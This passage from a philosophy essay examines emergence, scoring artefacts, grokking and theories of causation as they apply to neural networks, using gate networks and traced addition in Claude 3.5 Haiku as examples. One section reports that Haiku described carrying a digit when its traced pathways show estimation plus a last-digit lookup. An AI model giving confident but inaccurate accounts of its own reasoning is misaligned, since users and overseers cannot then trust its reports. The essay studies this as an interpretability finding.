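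The carry network's capacity is resultant in this sense. Its output is ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10), where s is the sum of the two digits. We can see from this formula that the output is 0 when s is at most 9 and 1 when s is at least 10, without running the network on all hundred pairs of digits. Nobody knows such a shortcut for most capacities of a large language model, so we have to run the model to find out what it answers. A capacity is weakly emergent if no shortcut exists.

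Weak emergence is compatible with supervenience, because a simulation, however long, gives the same result for any two networks with the same weights, inputs and arithmetic.

David Chalmers, quoted in *Fait-divers on emergence by David Chalmers* (2025), calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced from low-level truths even in principle. His definition of weak emergence differs slightly from Bedau's because it requires only that the truths be unexpected given the low-level principles.

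Someone who believes in strong emergence can still think that the low level determines the high level. C. D. Broad held such a view in 1925, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. He thought that lower-level features "completely determined" an emergent feature, but that we could not deduce it from any amount of knowledge about the parts in isolation or in other wholes. These claims can both be true if an extra law of nature connects the two levels. Chalmers suggests that there may be higher-level laws, according to a forum discussion titled *Weak and Strong Emergence, what is it?*

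Strong emergence therefore denies supervenience that holds under any laws of nature, but it may allow supervenience that depends on those laws. On Bedau's definition, it also denies that the causal powers of the parts fix those of the whole. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) similarly argues that only weak emergence is compatible with the view that everything is physical.

A capacity that we define by a network's outputs can be at most weakly emergent. If a network's capacity to add had a causal power that its multiplications and additions did not account for, and this power affected its answers, the network would sometimes output a different number from the one its arithmetic gives. Anyone could discover this by redoing the calculation, but it cannot happen on a computer that works correctly.

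### Scores that produce jumps

Whether a capacity seems to appear abruptly depends partly on how researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a steady improvement can look like a jump if researchers give no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

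| Probability for each digit | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the score from about 11% to about 60%, though the model has gone from two wrong digits per answer to one in every two answers. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With p at 0.5, a model has about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a hundred-question test, and we might conclude that it can't add at all.

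Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition became smooth curves. When they used more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under one of two scores. One score gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first.

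The same reasoning applies to figures for three-digit addition that *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes from an earlier survey. A model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the models would have got a single digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Accuracy per digit would then have improved fairly steadily, by 21 points when the size about doubled and by 50 points when it grew by a further factor of 13.

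Independence is a rough assumption, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. A model that got every digit right in 80% of sums and every digit wrong in the rest would also have p = 0.8, but it would score 80%, not 11%. How much a score exaggerates an improvement therefore depends on whether a model's errors occur together.

Du and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that the Brier score, a smooth score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions, can also mislead, because it can improve without any progress on the task. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Both are right a quarter of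 the time, because their answers don't depend on the question.

Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. They found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain point, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that this tipping point remains even with continuous scores. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the choice of score can explain many reported jumps, but it doesn't follow that it explains all of them.

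### Jumps and internal organisation

Krakauer and colleagues would call a capacity emergent only if the network has formed a coarser internal organisation that lets us predict its behaviour without tracking every weight and activation. Whether the capacity appears abruptly is irrelevant to them. A fluid, their standard example, has emergent properties even if nothing about it changes suddenly. Conversely, nobody would call it emergence when a computer program suddenly starts working because someone added its last missing loop.

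Their requirement resembles the search for a minimal base. They conclude that a model's external behaviour cannot establish emergence by itself. One of the better candidates they discuss is a transformer that was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They consider the evidence incomplete even in this case. A later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they find only weak evidence that the model used the representation to choose moves.

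Another weakness of comparing models of different sizes is that other things change along with size. Larger models have usually also had more computation in training. Wei and colleagues mention Gopher, with 280 billion weights, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, which were trained with similar amounts of computation. Both did much better than chance on a test of general knowledge, while models with about 10 billion weights or fewer scored at chance. If we had seen only Gopher's result, we might have thought that the capacity required 280 billion weights.

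### Delayed generalisation

A small network that learns modular addition shows more clearly what can happen before a sudden improvement. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

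The finished network added numbers using waves of five frequencies, a method that Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured the network's errors after altering its outputs in two ways. For the "excluded loss", they removed the waves of those five frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. For the "restricted loss", they kept only those waves. Memorised answers hardly depend on a few particular waves, so a network that has only memorised should have a low excluded loss.

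| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle period, the network's performance on training and unseen pairs hardly changed, but the rising excluded loss shows that its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies. The network would perform about the same on an ordinary test early and late in this period, although it mostly recalled its answers early on and largely calculated them later. A flat performance curve is therefore poor evidence that a network isn't changing internally.

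The restricted loss needs more cautious interpretation. Its filter keeps only waves that depend on a + b, so the filter supplies some of the structure of addition, much as a flexible alignment map can supply part of an algorithm. The excluded loss doesn't have this problem, because it measures how much performance worsens when the waves are removed.

These results also show that a network can have a circuit for a capacity without having the capacity. Late in the middle period, the network already contained a circuit for addition but still failed on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that the sudden improvement came as the network lost the parts that had memorised the training pairs. The capacity to add new pairs therefore depended on both the circuit and what the rest of the network contributed to the output.

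Unlike the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues removed, this one appears in the loss, which is a continuous score. The network's outputs change abruptly even though its internal computations change gradually. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a part of training that pushes weights towards zero and so favours the circuit, which needs smaller weights than memorisation does. When they tested this by reducing weight decay, the network took much longer to generalise, and without weight decay or a similar constraint it did not generalise at all. This is stronger evidence than a record of the weights' size, which could only have shown that they shrank at about the time the network generalised.

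### Predicting a jump

Nanda and colleagues could not have used their measures to predict when the network would generalise, because they learned which frequencies mattered from the finished network. They say they lack a theory of when such a transition will occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limitation in more recent work, where researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first, then apply their measures to earlier stages of training.

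The same review reports more successful predictions by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that achieves the same result with smaller weights. From this they correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising, and in "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partly. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it comes from small networks whose data and training the researchers controlled.

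The evidence is less settled for language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous changes in continuous measures taken inside the models, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot be the whole explanation for sudden changes. Such transitions are easier to find in a completed training run than to forecast. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

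The failure of some networks of a given kind, even large ones, to show a capacity is weak evidence that networks of that kind cannot have it. GPT-3, even with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and without the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

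### Transformers with random inner weights

Training may also use computations that a network could already perform. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the input and output layers of two-layer transformers and left all the weights in between at their random initial values. The input layer turns each token and its position into a vector, and the output layer turns the final vector into scores for the possible answers. The table compares these networks with fully trained ones. Width is the number of components in each vector.

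| Task | Random inner weights, width 1,024 | Random inner weights, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Finding a value given earlier in the input | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The random layers must do the non-linear combining that modular addition requires, because the trained layers cannot. The input layer handles each token separately, so it cannot combine the two numbers in a sum, and the output layer only takes weighted sums of the final vector. The bracket task has only four tokens, and the random layers were enough for it even when the researchers left the codes for position untrained, so a network could do it perfectly with about 8,000 trained numbers.

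The random layers are not enough by themselves, however. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy on unseen modular additions was 0.4%, about the same as guessing. The capacity seems to depend on the fit between the trained layers and the random ones. We would expect a network to fail if we replaced its input and output layers with those of a network with different random weights, even though each network adds perfectly with its own layers.

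The method worked consistently for different random starts, so the minimal base requires far less detail than the exact inner weights contain, and width matters more than those exact weights. Zhong and Andreas think a wide random network already performs many simple computations on small subsets of its possible activations, and that training the input layer steers the activations into a useful subset. In support of this, random transformers could imitate other small networks well only if those networks used few dimensions.

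The trained input layers arranged the numbers in circles for modular addition, as fully trained networks often do. Zhong and Andreas call the result similar to the Clock. One of their two measures supports this, but the other is closer to the earlier Pizza network's value than to the Clock network's.

Other capacities depended much more on training the inner weights. A fully trained network memorised 80.5% of a set of arbitrary associations between numbers, while one with random inner weights memorised 4.5%. After training on simple children's stories, a transformer of width 512 with random inner weights predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The stories written by the transformer with random inner weights were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

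Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training gradually develops the computations available in the random weights or builds different ones. Test scores recorded during training cannot distinguish these processes, because both could produce the same curve. A first test would be to reset the inner weights of a fully trained network to their original random values and measure how much of the capacity remains.

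## Which level of description explains an output

Even if the weights and activations determine everything a network can do, they may not best explain a particular answer. When a model answers "7 + 5" with 12, we could explain the answer by citing the voltages in its chip, its activations, a circuit, an algorithm or its capacity to add. According to one argument in the philosophy of mind, at most one of these can have caused the answer.

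### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that if mental states supervene on physical states without being identical to them, the physical states leave the mental ones nothing to cause. We can apply his argument to the three-gate network that compares two pairs of objects. When the objects in the first pair differ, the first two hidden units have activations (1, 0) or (0, 1), and we might say the network represents the first pair as different.

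1. This representation supervenes on the activations but is distinct from them, because either (1, 0) or (0, 1) can realise it.
2. The activations are sufficient for the output.
3. If one thing is sufficient for an output, nothing distinct from it also causes that output, unless the output has two independent causes, as when two bullets hit a target at once.
4. The representation and the activations are not independent causes.
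5. Therefore, the representation does not cause the output.

The same reasoning applies to capacities. If the activations are sufficient to produce the answer 12, the model's ability to add seems to play no part.

Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes step 3 look like common sense with an example from a novel. A boy points to the east at dawn and believes he has made the sun rise. The sun would have risen without him, so his pointing contributed nothing.

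But step 3 is too strong as stated. The activations of the second hidden layer are also sufficient for the output, so by step 3 the first hidden layer would cause nothing either. Brad Weslake, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024), therefore exempts causes that lie on the same causal chain. This exemption doesn't cover the representation, which comes neither before nor after the activations that realise it.

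The argument also applies to the activations, because they supervene on the voltages in the chip, and those voltages are sufficient for whatever appears on the screen. Weslake thinks the problem arises for every science that has a more basic one, although Kim denied this. If Weslake is right, the argument implies that matrix multiplication doesn't cause anything either, which is similar to Klein's reply about logic gates.

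### Yablo's test on the gate network

Yablo rejects step 3 for states that are related as part to whole. He uses "part" in an unusual sense: drinking the hemlock is part of guzzling it, because guzzling is drinking and something more. In his best-known example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson patch. The patch's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but nobody concludes that its being red made no difference.

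To choose between such candidates, Yablo requires a cause to be proportional to its effect: it must include enough to produce the effect and nothing unnecessary. One candidate screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first present and the second absent. A proportional cause screens off every more detailed version of itself, and no less detailed version screens it off. Redness screens off crimson because the pigeon would still have pecked if the patch had been a different shade of red. Colour does not screen off redness, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a patch of some other colour.

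We can run this test on the gate network with the input (0, 1, 1, 1) by setting the first two hidden units by hand and leaving the other two at zero.

| (H₁, H₂) | First pair | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the actual values | Differs | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Differs | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Matches | 0 | 1 |

Swapping (0, 1) for (1, 0) does not change the answer, because the later layers use only the sum H₁ + H₂. The state "the first pair differs" therefore screens off the exact activations, so it is the proportional cause of the answer. A less detailed state, "the network has compared the first pair", also occurs with (0, 0), where the answer is 1, so it does not screen off whether the pair differs.

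The result depends on which inputs we consider. With fractional inputs, the network fails when one difference is more than 199 times the other, so it gets (0, 1, 0, 0.001) wrong but (0, 1, 0, 0.01) right. "Both pairs differ" is true of both inputs, so the proportional cause of the mistake has to include the sizes of the activations. Explaining a network's failures can therefore require a finer level of description than explaining its successes.

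Several critics deny that mental states are related to physical states as red is to crimson. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that two common accounts of the mental rule out this relation. *Crimson brain, red mind* adds that a specific property should not fall under more than one general property of this kind. The gate network breaks that rule, since (0, 1) is a case of both "the first pair differs" and "H₁ is zero", and neither of these includes the other. But the screening-off test does not need the rule to give a clear answer. Yablo's wider notion of part and whole also covers a conjunction and its conjuncts, which are not related as colours and shades are.

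The test also tends to favour descriptions that are too general, which is a harder problem. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a version of the pigeon example in which food, a tickle under the chin or an electric current in the brain would also have made the bird peck. The most proportional cause then seems to be that the bird had a red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current. In the gate network, the answer would also have been 0 if the first pair had matched and the second had differed. If we allow both pairs to vary, the proportional cause becomes "exactly one pair differs", which is the condition under which the correct answer is 0. We could have stated that condition without looking inside the network. One proposed solution is to weigh a description's generality against its naturalness, but we then need a way to measure naturalness.

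### Intervening on something that supervenes

James Woodward's theory of causation is close to what interpretability researchers do in practice. On this theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while we hold fixed every other variable that does not lie on a path from X to Y. Applied strictly, this definition means the representation in the gate network is not a cause, because we cannot change whether the first pair differs while holding H₁ and H₂ fixed. Michael Baumgartner concluded that on Woodward's definitions, supervening properties cause nothing.

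Woodward replied in 2015 that when testing whether X is a cause, we do not have to hold fixed the base on which X supervenes. We change the representation by changing H₁ and H₂, and setting them to (0, 0) changes the answer, so the representation is a cause. Shapiro, whom Vera Hoffmann-Kolss quotes in Robertson and Wilson, says that asking whether a property has an influence beyond that of its base is the wrong test.

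Hoffmann-Kolss argues that the exemption is too permissive. Suppose someone always takes a useless pill with a large glass of water, and the water relieves a headache. To discover that the pill is useless, we have to hold the water fixed. Now define a variable for whether the person took both the pill and the water or neither. This variable and the water together determine whether the person took the pill, so the water belongs to a base on which taking the pill supervenes. Under the exemption we no longer have to hold the water fixed, so the useless pill counts as a cure. Defining B₂ in the same way, as whether D₁ and D₂ agree, made Geiger and colleagues' second circuit look like the three-gate one.

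Weslake's version avoids this by allowing two variables into the same causal model only if we can set each independently. We can't do this with the representation and its activations, so a test of one never has to hold the other fixed. Hoffmann-Kolss points out that this version must distinguish two kinds of necessity. The length of a pendulum fixes its period by a law of nature, and if that kind of necessity kept two variables out of the same model, length could not be a cause of the period.

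A neural network raises the same difficulty. If we treat the network as pure mathematics, its first hidden layer determines the second with the same necessity that makes 7 + 5 equal 12. On a running computer, however, a researcher can overwrite the second layer without changing the first, so both can appear in the same causal model. The theory therefore applies to a network as a process running on a machine, not as a formula.

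Weslake thinks a different problem remains, which he illustrates with a pocket calculator. The meaning of its internal states depends partly on the circuitry and partly on how people interpret the display. If we hold the interpretation fixed and press 6 instead of 5, both the meaning of the internal state and the display change, so by Woodward's test the meaning causes the display. But Weslake, following Michael Rescorla, denies that meanings cause a calculator's outputs.

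Yet the presence of air has the same structure. If we hold the oxygen fixed, changing the other gases in the air makes no difference to whether a match lights, but removing the oxygen does. Here most people would say the air was a cause. Weslake concludes that the theory needs a further way to tell the two cases apart.

This matters for claims that a language model's states represent something, since what they represent may depend on the model's history or its users. It does not affect "the first pair differs" if we define that state by activations alone. Yablo gives a reason to mention outside facts anyway. In his example, he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris, and the internal states that would count as believing this may have nothing in common except that they concern Paris. Similarly, the states that stand for a certain number in separately trained networks may share no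 simple internal description.

### List and Menzies

Christian List and Peter Menzies proposed in 2009 that, in the relevant situations, an effect should occur when its cause does and be absent when its cause is absent. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* illustrates the idea with a monkey that reaches for something. If the monkey would still have reached with a slightly different brain state realising the same intention, then the reaching varies with the intention rather than with the exact brain state. On this account, the higher-level state is the cause and the lower-level one is not, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

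However, the proposal's result depends on which situations are relevant, and it is not obvious which ones are. For the input (0, 1, 1, 1), changing either of the first two digits makes the first pair match and changes the answer. Getting the hidden values (1, 0) requires changing both. If only the inputs with the fewest changes are relevant, the answer changes whenever the activations (0, 1) are absent, so the exact activations count as a cause too. If all sixteen inputs are relevant, the network sometimes answers 0 without those activations, so they no longer count as a cause.

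In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Menzies points to contrastive causation, which makes this choice explicit. Having (0, 1) rather than (0, 0) made a difference to the answer, but having (0, 1) rather than (1, 0) did not. Both are true, and each corresponds to a different experiment.

Kim's supporters could still reply that the activations were sufficient for the answer, whether or not they count as difference-makers. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* accepts that the proposal does not address a version of the argument based on sufficiency. To answer that version, we have to reject step 3 directly. The cases of red and crimson give us a good reason to do so, because the sufficiency of being crimson does not exclude the sufficiency of being red.

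Woodward later takes the more modest position that proportionality permits coarse explanations without requiring them. He also notes that in practice nobody has the full physical explanation. That does not apply to neural networks, because anyone with the weights can list every activation. A coarser description of a network therefore has to be useful for some reason other than missing information.

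### Six descriptions of one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced how features in the model influence one another, using a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret. They found two parallel pathways. One combines the numbers' rough sizes to get a total of about 92. The other looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total that ends in 5. Later features combine these results to give 95.

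The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. According to its reply, it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

The table lists six descriptions of this answer, from the chip to the model's own account, with a "what if" question each one answers and a failure each one predicts.

| Description | What if … | Predicted failure |
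|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the chip | the server added the terms of a sum in another order? | A changed answer if two tokens have almost equal scores |
| Activations | a certain activation were zero, or the prompt said 37? | Any failure, but only by calculating that case |
| Parallel pathways | we disabled the lookup for 6 and 9? | An answer of about the right size with the wrong last digit |
| Algorithm | the estimate were 89 instead of 92? | 85, which is wrong by exactly ten |
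| Capacity to add | the prompt asked for 48 + 23? | None under the stated conditions |
| The model's own account | the model forgot to carry? | 85, if the account were true |

The chip performs the same kinds of operation for every two-digit sum, so a description of those operations alone does not explain why the answer was 95 and not 94. The activations do explain it, and calculating them for any other sum shows what the network will answer. Unlike a list of activations, the pathways also let us predict when two sums will fail in the same way. If we disabled the lookup, we would expect wrong last digits in every sum that relies on it, but the answers should stay about the right size. If we disabled the estimate, the last digits should stay right but the sizes should be wrong.

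The algorithm doesn't specify which features carry out its steps. In its simplest form, it estimates the total, finds the last digit, and picks whichever number ending in that digit is closest to the estimate. If the last digit is 5, an estimate of 92 leads it to pick 95, but an estimate of 89 leads it to pick 85. Any system that added this way, whatever it was made of, would make errors of ten when its estimate was off by more than five. Lindsey and colleagues did not show that Haiku always combines the two results by this exact rule, so the prediction would need testing.

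Forgetting to carry also turns 95 into 85, so we can't tell from this one mistake which method the model used. We could find out by testing it on 31 + 54. This sum involves no carry, so an answer of 75 or 95 instead of 85 could come from a bad estimate but not from forgetting to carry.

The capacity explains less about how the model got this answer, but it rules out a coincidence like the one with the model told to output 57. We can't use it to predict which wrong answer Haiku will give when it fails.

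Robertson and Wilson observe that explanations at different levels usually complement each other, while explanations at the same level tend to compete. A lightning strike and a changing climate can both explain a bushfire, but a lightning strike and a discarded match are competing explanations. Similarly, "Haiku can add" is compatible with "Haiku estimated the total and looked up the last digit". The model's own account, that it carried the 1, competes with the second explanation because it describes a different procedure for the same calculation, and the traced pathways contain no carrying step.

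Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, but had to learn separately how to add without writing anything down. The model's explanation could still be true if the surrounding software let it write out the columns, because it might then carry the 1 on the page and use what it had written.

The tracing also has limits, since the substitute model only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they found the lookup for 6 and 9 active outside explicit sums, for example when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. This is better evidence that the lookup is a reusable part of the model than another correct sum would have been.

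### Does the implementation matter?

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could at best be implementations of the symbol-manipulating systems that psychologists already described. If so, networks would add nothing to a theory of the mind, just as the design of a chip adds nothing to a theory of chess. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accept one important point from this objection, which is that a network's success does not show that older theories were wrong, because the network may have learned the structures those theories describe.

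But McGrath and Russin think the objection confuses two kinds of autonomy. Psychology is ontologically autonomous if we cannot identify its states with physical ones, and methodologically autonomous if we can and must study the mind without studying what implements it. They argue that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, but that methodological autonomy does not follow. They accuse Bechtel and Mundale, who opposed multiple realisation, of relying on the same supposed link between the two kinds of autonomy.

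People can play chess with carved pieces, with coconuts or on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. A player who knows the rules can ignore the material, but someone working out the rules by watching a game can learn a lot from the fact that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape.

Haiku's addition puts us in the second position. In a strict sense of "implement", a system implements column addition only if its internal steps match the columns and carries we specified beforehand, and Haiku's traced pathways do not match them. In a looser sense, Haiku implements addition because it reliably gives the right totals, but we have to look inside to find the steps it uses. McGrath and Russin argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn use the loose sense to classify a network as an implementation and then the strict sense to dismiss it as uninformative.

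Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a detailed enough map of the parts will explain everything. Studies of how language models recall facts located layers that carry the information, but editing those layers did not reliably have the effect those findings suggested. Vilas and colleagues want explanations at each level to constrain those at the others. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they understood those circuits better only after proposing what steps speech processing requires. In Haiku's case, researchers could hardly have recognised a lookup for last digits without some idea of how addition works, and their findings then corrected the idea that the model carries digits when it adds.

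### One true explanation or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network already contains the explanation of its behaviour, which researchers have to extract. They accept that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts, but add that knowing these facts exactly is not the same as understanding the network. An explanation has to compress the facts in a way that helps people understand. For example, there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers to add, but a table of 100 digit pairs gives the last digit of every sum.

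They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer. This is a stricter test than giving the same outputs. The school method gives the right total for every pair, so it predicts every correct answer Haiku gives, but it fails this test because its steps don't match Haiku's activations. A complete copy of the activations would match best, so the definition must also require compression. It must also specify how a step such as "the total is about 92" corresponds to a set of activations, which brings back the problem of choosing an alignment map.

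In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes can require different and even cross-cutting models of the same system. Biologists explain organisms by organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is uniquely the mechanism. Pluralism still requires each explanation to support prediction and intervention, and the story about carrying fails by that standard too.

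Suppose Haiku answered 85. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, this slip would be a problem for engineers and would not change the theory of addition. McGrath and Russin would treat it as a clue to the steps the model uses. For Williams and colleagues, the best explanation would depend on whether we wanted to repair the model, predict its next mistake or decide whether to trust it to add up a bill. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could agree that the explanation might serve any of these purposes, but would insist that there is a fact about which internal step went wrong.

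The last two positions conflict more directly over how finely to divide the model. Sparse autoencoders often exhibit "feature splitting", where a setting the researcher chooses determines whether one feature or several narrower ones appear. One researcher might find a single feature for adding 6 and 9, while another finds three, each active for totals of a different size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a model has a unique ideal explanation, so at most one of these divisions can match it exactly. Williams and colleagues see no need to choose if both are useful.

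We could settle part of this dispute by disabling the three narrow features one at a time and swapping one for another. If no swap changes any answer, the three are like (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the gate network, and Yablo's test favours treating them as one. If one affects only sums and another only the years of journal volumes, someone who wants to change how the model dates journals without harming its addition needs to treat them as separate features.
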